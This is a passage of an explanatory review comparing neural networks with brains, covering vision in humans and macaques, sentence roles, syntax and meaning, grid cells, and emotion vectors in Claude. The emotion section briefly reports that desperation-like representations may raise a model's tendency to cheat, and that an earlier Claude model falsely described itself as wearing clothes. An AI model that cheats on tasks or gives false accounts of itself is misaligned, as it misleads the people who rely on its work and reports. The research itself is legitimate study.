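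The Platonic hypothesis proposes that networks converge because their data come from the same world. Evidence that the shared dimensions depend instead on how people take photographs would count against it. Researchers could test this by training one group of networks on ordinary photographs and another on video from cameras that animals wear, then comparing both groups with brains using images unlike either training set, such as drawings. Chen and Bonner say that nobody yet knows how far the universal dimensions extend to drawings.

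Most of these networks process single images, whereas the brain's response unfolds over time, and training on video may also help with this problem. *Better, But Not Sufficient* (2026) compared video-trained and image-trained networks with responses at 131 sites in macaque IT cortex while monkeys watched 300-millisecond clips. It reports that video-trained networks better explained the late responses of some neurons, while networks trained on still images better explained the same neurons' early responses.

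## What follows for claims about human vision, language and emotion

Researchers have used matches between networks and brains to draw conclusions about people and other animals, for example that language has shaped human vision, or that the brain represents sentences much as a language model does. Later experiments have tested several of these conclusions. Researchers studying emotion reason in the other direction, from what people are like to what a language model might do.

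### Whether language shaped human vision

Networks that learn to match pictures with text, such as CLIP, are among the best predictors of how the human visual cortex responds to pictures. Language models that have never processed an image can also predict these responses, using only captions. From these findings, some researchers concluded that the visual cortex might itself be "language-aligned", meaning that language influences how it organises what people see.

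Conwell, McMahon and colleagues (2025), in *Monkey See, Model Knew*, looked for the same match in macaques, which have no language. Four people and six macaques saw the same 1,000 photographs. For the language models, the team averaged the activity vectors for five captions of each photograph, then fitted a linear map from these averages to brain activity. The table gives the average encoding scores.

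| Brain region | Networks trained on images | Language models | Networks trained on images and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human occipitotemporal cortex (high-level vision) | 0.365 | 0.332 | 0.365 |
| Macaque IT cortex (high-level vision) | 0.441 | 0.338 | 0.415 |
| Human early visual cortex | 0.335 | 0.178 | 0.333 |
| Macaque V1 (one animal) | 0.341 | 0.107 | 0.348 |

Language models predicted high-level visual activity about as well in macaques as in people. Networks trained on both text and images had no clear advantage over networks trained on images alone in predicting activity in either species. The language models that best predicted human responses also tended to best predict macaque responses (rank correlation of 0.64).

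High-level visual areas respond differently to animals and landscapes in both species, so a model that has separate vectors for "dog" and "beach" can predict some of the activity in these areas from a caption such as "a dog on a beach". Captions contain little information about where the edges in a picture lie, which would explain the poor scores in early visual areas. Conwell and colleagues conclude that the match reflects regularities in the visual world, which people's descriptions preserve.

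The original inference fails because the evidence for an effect of language also appears in animals that have no language. Language may still have affected human vision, though. It could have pushed the human visual cortex towards categories that macaques learn just by looking. The language models also reached 91 per cent of the image networks' score in people, but only 77 per cent in macaques.

Conwell and colleagues tested whether language explained that gap by dividing up the variance in human high-level visual activity that their predictors could explain. About 67 per cent was shared with macaque IT cortex and at least one of the two best models. Of the rest, the image network alone accounted for 18.4 percentage points and the language model alone for 14.6. The language model thus accounted for slightly less than the image network, whereas we would expect it to account for more if language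 had made human vision different. The gap may have other causes. The macaque recordings covered only the first 150 milliseconds after each picture appeared, whereas a brain scan includes later activity, and the macaques had seen far fewer kinds of scene.

The language model did have an advantage in some brain regions, including the extrastriate body area, which responds to bodies and plays a part in social perception. That area would be a sensible place to look for a real effect of language, perhaps by comparing people with similar visual experience but different language experience.

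### Who did what to whom

Language models predict brain activity during reading better than older models that give a word the same vector in every context. But in ordinary text, sentences with different meanings usually contain different words, so a model that tracks only the words can also predict brain activity well. Accurate prediction is therefore not enough to conclude that language models represent the meaning of a sentence as the brain does.

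For *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) wrote 108 sentences to separate the effect of a sentence's words from the effect of their order. They started from six base sentences, such as "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director", and made 17 variations on each. Some variations added details or replaced a word. Others swapped the roles, as in "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment", which keeps all the words but describes a different event.

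Thirty people read the sentences in a 7-tesla scanner, most of them seeing each sentence four times, and answered occasional questions about what they had read. Fodor and colleagues then used RSA to compare the brain with four main kinds of model:

- **Word average.** This model averages a fixed vector for each word and ignores word order.
- **Transformers.** The team scored five networks separately and averaged the scores.
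- **Graph.** This model represents a sentence as a diagram whose labelled links connect an action to the people and things involved.
- **Roles.** This model sorts the words into eight roles, such as verb, agent (the one who acts) and patient (the one acted on), and gives each role its own vector.

The word average gives the two sentences about the cameraman the same vector. The role model can distinguish them because it compares agents with agents and patients with patients. For each role that two sentences share, it adds 0.5 to the cosine between the vectors in that role. It then averages the results, giving the verb a weight of 3 and the agent and patient a weight of 2 each.

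Suppose we compare "The director thanked the cameraman" with "The cameraman thanked the director", and the cosine between "director" and "cameraman" is 0.2. The verbs are identical and score 1.5, while the pair of agents and the pair of patients each score 0.7. The weighted average is (3 × 1.5 + 2 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.7)/7, or about 1.04, compared with 1.5 for two identical sentences.

Across all 5,778 sentence pairs, every model correlated positively with the brain's language regions, since most pairs have few words in common. The important pairs are the 918 that share a base sentence. The table gives the correlations for these pairs, along with the models' correlations with similarity ratings from nearly 500 other people.

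| Model | Correlation with the brain's language regions | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Word average | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Graph | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Roles | 0.070 | 0.683 |

A negative correlation can arise when a model represents the swapped sentences as very similar but the brain's responses to them are relatively different. The transformers did better than the word average but worse than the two models that represent roles explicitly. For these sentences, then, the overall geometry of the transformers' representations does not match the brain's, and the earlier inference does not hold.

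It is less clear what the brain patterns represent. In *When word order matters*, human ratings of the same sentence pairs had almost no correlation with the patterns. Fodor and colleagues suggest that the tasks were too different, since the raters compared sentences side by side while the people in the scanner read them one at a time. But the mismatch may instead mean that the patterns reflect something narrower than the meaning of the whole sentence. The graph model's score also depends on how researchers measure similarity, and it was much worse when the team compared the same graphs in another way. A reviewer had raised this problem about an earlier version of the study.

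GPT-4 could evidently identify who did what to whom, even though these roles have little influence on the vectors that transformers produce for whole sentences. When Fodor and colleagues asked it to rate the sentence pairs, its ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.838, higher than for any of the models in the table. They had also used GPT-4 to sort the words for the role model. They emphasise that the study doesn't show that transformers are unable to identify the roles.

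Denning, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?*, found a similar split inside four language models. They started from 94 sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author". The models' activity for this sentence was closer to their activity for "the author saved the lawyer", which reverses the roles, than for "the author was saved by the lawyer", which means the same thing. A second experiment found limited evidence of role information anywhere in the layers' main activity, but some attention heads tracked the roles reliably across grammatical forms.

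This fits Lampinen and colleagues' finding that a network can depend on a feature that accounts for little of the variance in its representations. The overall similarity between two sentences may therefore be a poor measure of which differences a network can use. Most of the models in both studies were small or several years old, so the results may not apply to the best models of 2026.

### Whether the brain separates syntax from meaning

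The success of the role model suggests that sentence structure affects the brain's response, but not that the brain processes structure separately from the meanings of words. Nastase and colleagues argue that the brain does not separate the two. In one brain study they describe, phrase length affected activity throughout the language network, and the same areas responded to meaning.

Nastase and colleagues also rely on a study by Kumar, Sumers and colleagues, *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain*. It split the language model BERT's processing into the contributions of individual attention heads, some of which specialise in particular grammatical relations. These contributions predicted activity in many language areas while people listened to stories, much better than a description of the grammatical relations alone. Nastase and colleagues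 conclude that the distinction between syntax and meaning "may be largely immaterial in terms of neural computation".

There is fairly good evidence that no language area deals only with syntax. But a brain can mix two kinds of information in the same neurons and still use them separately. In the three-unit network, every unit mixes danger and size, yet the robot's output depends only on danger. Neurons that receive input from a language area might likewise read syntax along one direction in its activity and meaning along another.

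Nastase and colleagues make a stronger argument from the finding that attention heads involved in identifying direct objects are also influenced by how plausible the object is. This suggests that syntax and meaning interact during processing, but the evidence comes from language models. To test the idea in people, researchers could train a decoder to identify the agent in plausible sentences, such as "the dog chased the postman", and test it on implausible ones, such as "the postman chased the dog". If plausibility affects how the brain represents the agent, the decoder should do worse on the implausible sentences.

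Even if the brain mixes syntax and meaning thoroughly, grammatical rules may still describe what it does. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, using three levels of explanation proposed by the vision scientist David Marr. The computational level describes the problem a system solves and its ideal solution. The algorithmic level describes the steps and representations the system uses to approximate that solution, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry them out. In Marr's example of flight, aerodynamics explains why birds can fly, while feathers and muscles explain how.

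A network trained on examples of addition could learn to add without any part of it representing "carry the one". The rules of arithmetic would still explain why it answers 85 when given 47 + 38, and would predict its answers to new sums, but not its mistakes, which depend on the steps it uses. Similarly, a grammar could be a good account of the problem speakers solve even if no neuron applies a grammatical rule.

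Griffiths and colleagues agree with much of what Nastase and colleagues say about the algorithmic level. Cognitive scientists used to argue that people must manipulate symbols, since they combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce an endless variety of sentences and learn from few examples. Networks can now do much of this too. About 67 per cent of the sentences GPT-2 produced, for instance, had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. These abilities are no longer good evidence for symbols in the brain.

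But the networks acquired the abilities by training on language, computer code and mathematics, which Griffiths and colleagues regard as products of symbolic systems. They think those systems remain part of the explanation. They also allow that some networks may carry out symbolic procedures internally, which researchers could discover by studying the networks' mechanisms.

Nastase and colleagues reject the idea that language models merely implement a symbolic system. They argue that the two differ even at the computational level, because the goal of a symbolic theory is to find a set of rules, while the goal of a language model is to produce fluent text that suits its context. They add that Marr's levels constrain one another, so a theory of language must take into account what neurons can do.

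One of their examples concerns a classic argument for symbols, that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", because either name can fill either position. This works less well for "Tyler loves pancakes" and "Pancakes love Tyler", so a rule about positions leaves something out, though it may still be a useful approximation. Griffiths and colleagues also accept that people depart from strict rules, and expect networks to describe those departures better than purely symbolic models do.

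Networks provide even weaker evidence about how humans learn. Griffiths and colleagues note that large language models train on trillions of words, while a person learns from roughly 10 million to 100 million. Networks trained on a human-sized amount of text are much less impressive, so the success of large language models does not show that people can learn a language without more built-in structure than these models have.

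### Grid cells in networks that track position

The dispute over navigation concerns grid cells, which are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a region closely connected to the hippocampus. As an animal moves around, each grid cell fires at regularly spaced places that form a triangular lattice across the floor. Place cells are in the hippocampus, and each fires at one or several seemingly random places.

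An animal can track its position by adding up its own movements, which is called path integration. In 2018 Banino and colleagues reported that a network trained to do this had developed units resembling grid cells, and other groups reported similar results. The findings suggested that grid cells emerge naturally when a system learns path integration, and that this might be why mammals have them.

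Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested the claim by training more than 11,000 networks with different designs and settings. Each network had to calculate its position in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square from a starting position and a series of velocities. Most learned to do this to within 10 centimetres, but few passed a lenient test for grid cells, which required only one unit to score above a threshold for grid-like firing.

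The result depended heavily on how the networks had to report their position. Grid cells did not emerge when the networks gave coordinates, or when each output unit only had to be most active at its own preferred place. They emerged when the researchers also required each unit's activity to fall below its usual level in a ring around that place, a pattern that real place cells do not show.

Older, hand-built models of grid cells help explain why the ring matters. In these models, neurons excite their near neighbours and inhibit those further away. The strength of the connection between two neurons at a distance x is

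W(x) = α_E exp(−x²/2σ_E²) − α_I exp(−x²/2σ_I²)

where α_E and σ_E are the strength and width of the excitation, and α_I and σ_I are those of the inhibition. When the inhibition is wider and strong enough, small disturbances grow into a repeating pattern. The fastest-growing pattern has a spatial frequency k given by

k² = [2/(σ_E² − σ_I²)] log(α_E σ_E³ / α_I σ_I³)

and it repeats at intervals of 2π/k. If σ_E is 1, σ_I is 2, α_E is 2 and α_I is 1, then k is about 0.96 and the pattern repeats every 6.5 units of distance. Doubling both widths doubles the spacing to 13. Without inhibition, the fastest-growing pattern has k = 0, which means uniform activity and no grid.

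According to a theory that Ben Sorscher and others had already published, the correlations between a trained network's target outputs play much the same role as W. A programmer who gives the targets a suitable ring of inhibition has therefore largely chosen the grid, including its spacing.

The simulations support this explanation. Nearly all the networks that formed grid cells had only one grid spacing, and Schaeffer and colleagues could change it by changing the width of the target outputs. Mammals, by contrast, have several groups of grid cells, each with a spacing roughly 1.4 times that of the group before. When the researchers made the target outputs more like real place cells, each responding in several places and over areas of different sizes, the networks still tracked position accurately but did not develop grid cells.

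In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied that the earlier theory correctly predicts when grid cells emerge robustly and when they fail to emerge. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) maintained that the networks almost never learn grid-like tuning unless researchers insert it by means unrelated to path integration.

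Even if Sorscher and colleagues are right about when grid cells emerge, learning path integration is not enough to produce them. Their reply defends a theory of what else is needed. The 2022 simulations cast some doubt on whether that theory is complete. In one search of 1,086 runs, within the range where the theory predicted grids, only one run did better than networks trained with the most successful kind of target. Two more runs with the same settings as that run but different random seeds did poorly.

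An earlier study found that networks of this kind predicted activity in the entorhinal cortex of mice almost as well as activity from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues noticed that activity in the best-scoring networks tended to vary along more dimensions, which gives a linear regression more independent signals to combine. This may explain how a network with few realistic grid cells could still score highly, though they describe the evidence as preliminary.

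The hand-built models have predicted experimental results better than the trained networks have. They implied that the relations between pairs of grid cells would stay the same across environments and behavioural states, and experiments later confirmed this. Schaeffer and colleagues think it highly unlikely that anyone would have predicted grid cells from the trained networks if neuroscientists had not already discovered them.

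### From human emotion to emotion vectors

People who feel desperate are usually more likely to cheat than people who feel calm. Sofroniew and colleagues give a reason to expect something similar in Claude. A frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so representing emotions helps a language model predict human writing. Later training teaches the model to write as an AI assistant, much as a novelist writes a character. Developers can't specify what this character should do in every situation, so the model also draws on what it has learned about human behaviour.

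The steering experiments supported this reasoning for Claude, but Llama's preferences mostly shifted the opposite way, so the inference does not automatically extend to other networks.

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has functional emotions, meaning that it expresses itself and behaves in ways modelled on people under the influence of an emotion, and that internal representations of emotion concepts produce this behaviour. They stress that functional emotions do not imply the subjective experience involved in a felt emotion. Steering can test whether a vector affects behaviour, but none of their experiments tests whether Claude feels anything.

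The same method could find vectors for many other concepts, including hunger and physical soreness. An emotion vector does not by itself show that Claude feels the emotion, just as a hunger vector would not show that Claude needs food. Sofroniew and colleagues studied emotions because these concepts seem to influence Claude's behaviour as an assistant especially often.

An active vector may also have little to do with how the assistant itself is supposed to feel. The team measured Claude's activity just before it replied to 12 emotional messages, including one from a user whose dog had died and one from a user whose home was being broken into. The "loving" vector was active for all 12. The team suggests that this reflects Claude's tendency to reply sympathetically, an explanation that assumes less than saying Claude loved each user.

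Human moods can persist while a person thinks about something else, but Sofroniew and colleagues found no such lasting state in Claude's activity. Inferring from people to Claude therefore works better for how emotions affect behaviour than for how they persist.

The team found no lasting state, but that does not settle whether Claude feels anything. They may have missed one, and feelings may not need to last, since people can feel a brief fright. Claude's own statements are not much help either, because it learned from human writing how people describe their feelings. A model's statements about itself can also be false, as when an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, claimed to be wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

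### Why some of the inferences held

The inferences about vision and navigation failed because researchers attributed a result to one cause when there were other possible causes. People have language, but they also see the same kinds of objects and scenes as macaques, and the macaque results showed that language was not necessary for the match with language models. The networks with grid cells had learned path integration, but their programmers had also given them a particular kind of target output. Tests of 11,000 networks showed that learning path integration was not sufficient to produce grid cells. Fodor and colleagues similarly had to separate sentence structure from word choice before they could see where the transformers differed from the brain. A higher similarity score on the original data would not have revealed any of this.

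The more successful inferences were narrower. Captions and the visual cortex carry some of the same information about a scene, and the brain's language areas respond to both syntax and meaning. The claim that emotion vectors affect Claude's behaviour was also narrow, and researchers could test it directly by changing the vectors.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest when we should expect a network and a brain to represent things similarly. Any system that finds ripe apples in colour photographs will need some representation of round, red objects, so we can reasonably expect one in both. But a large population of neurons can carry that information in many ways. The way a brain uses may depend on its energy supply, the number of neurons available and what later areas need, and a network trained on the same task has different constraints. The shared task therefore gives us more reason to expect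 the same information in both systems than to expect individual units to behave like individual neurons.
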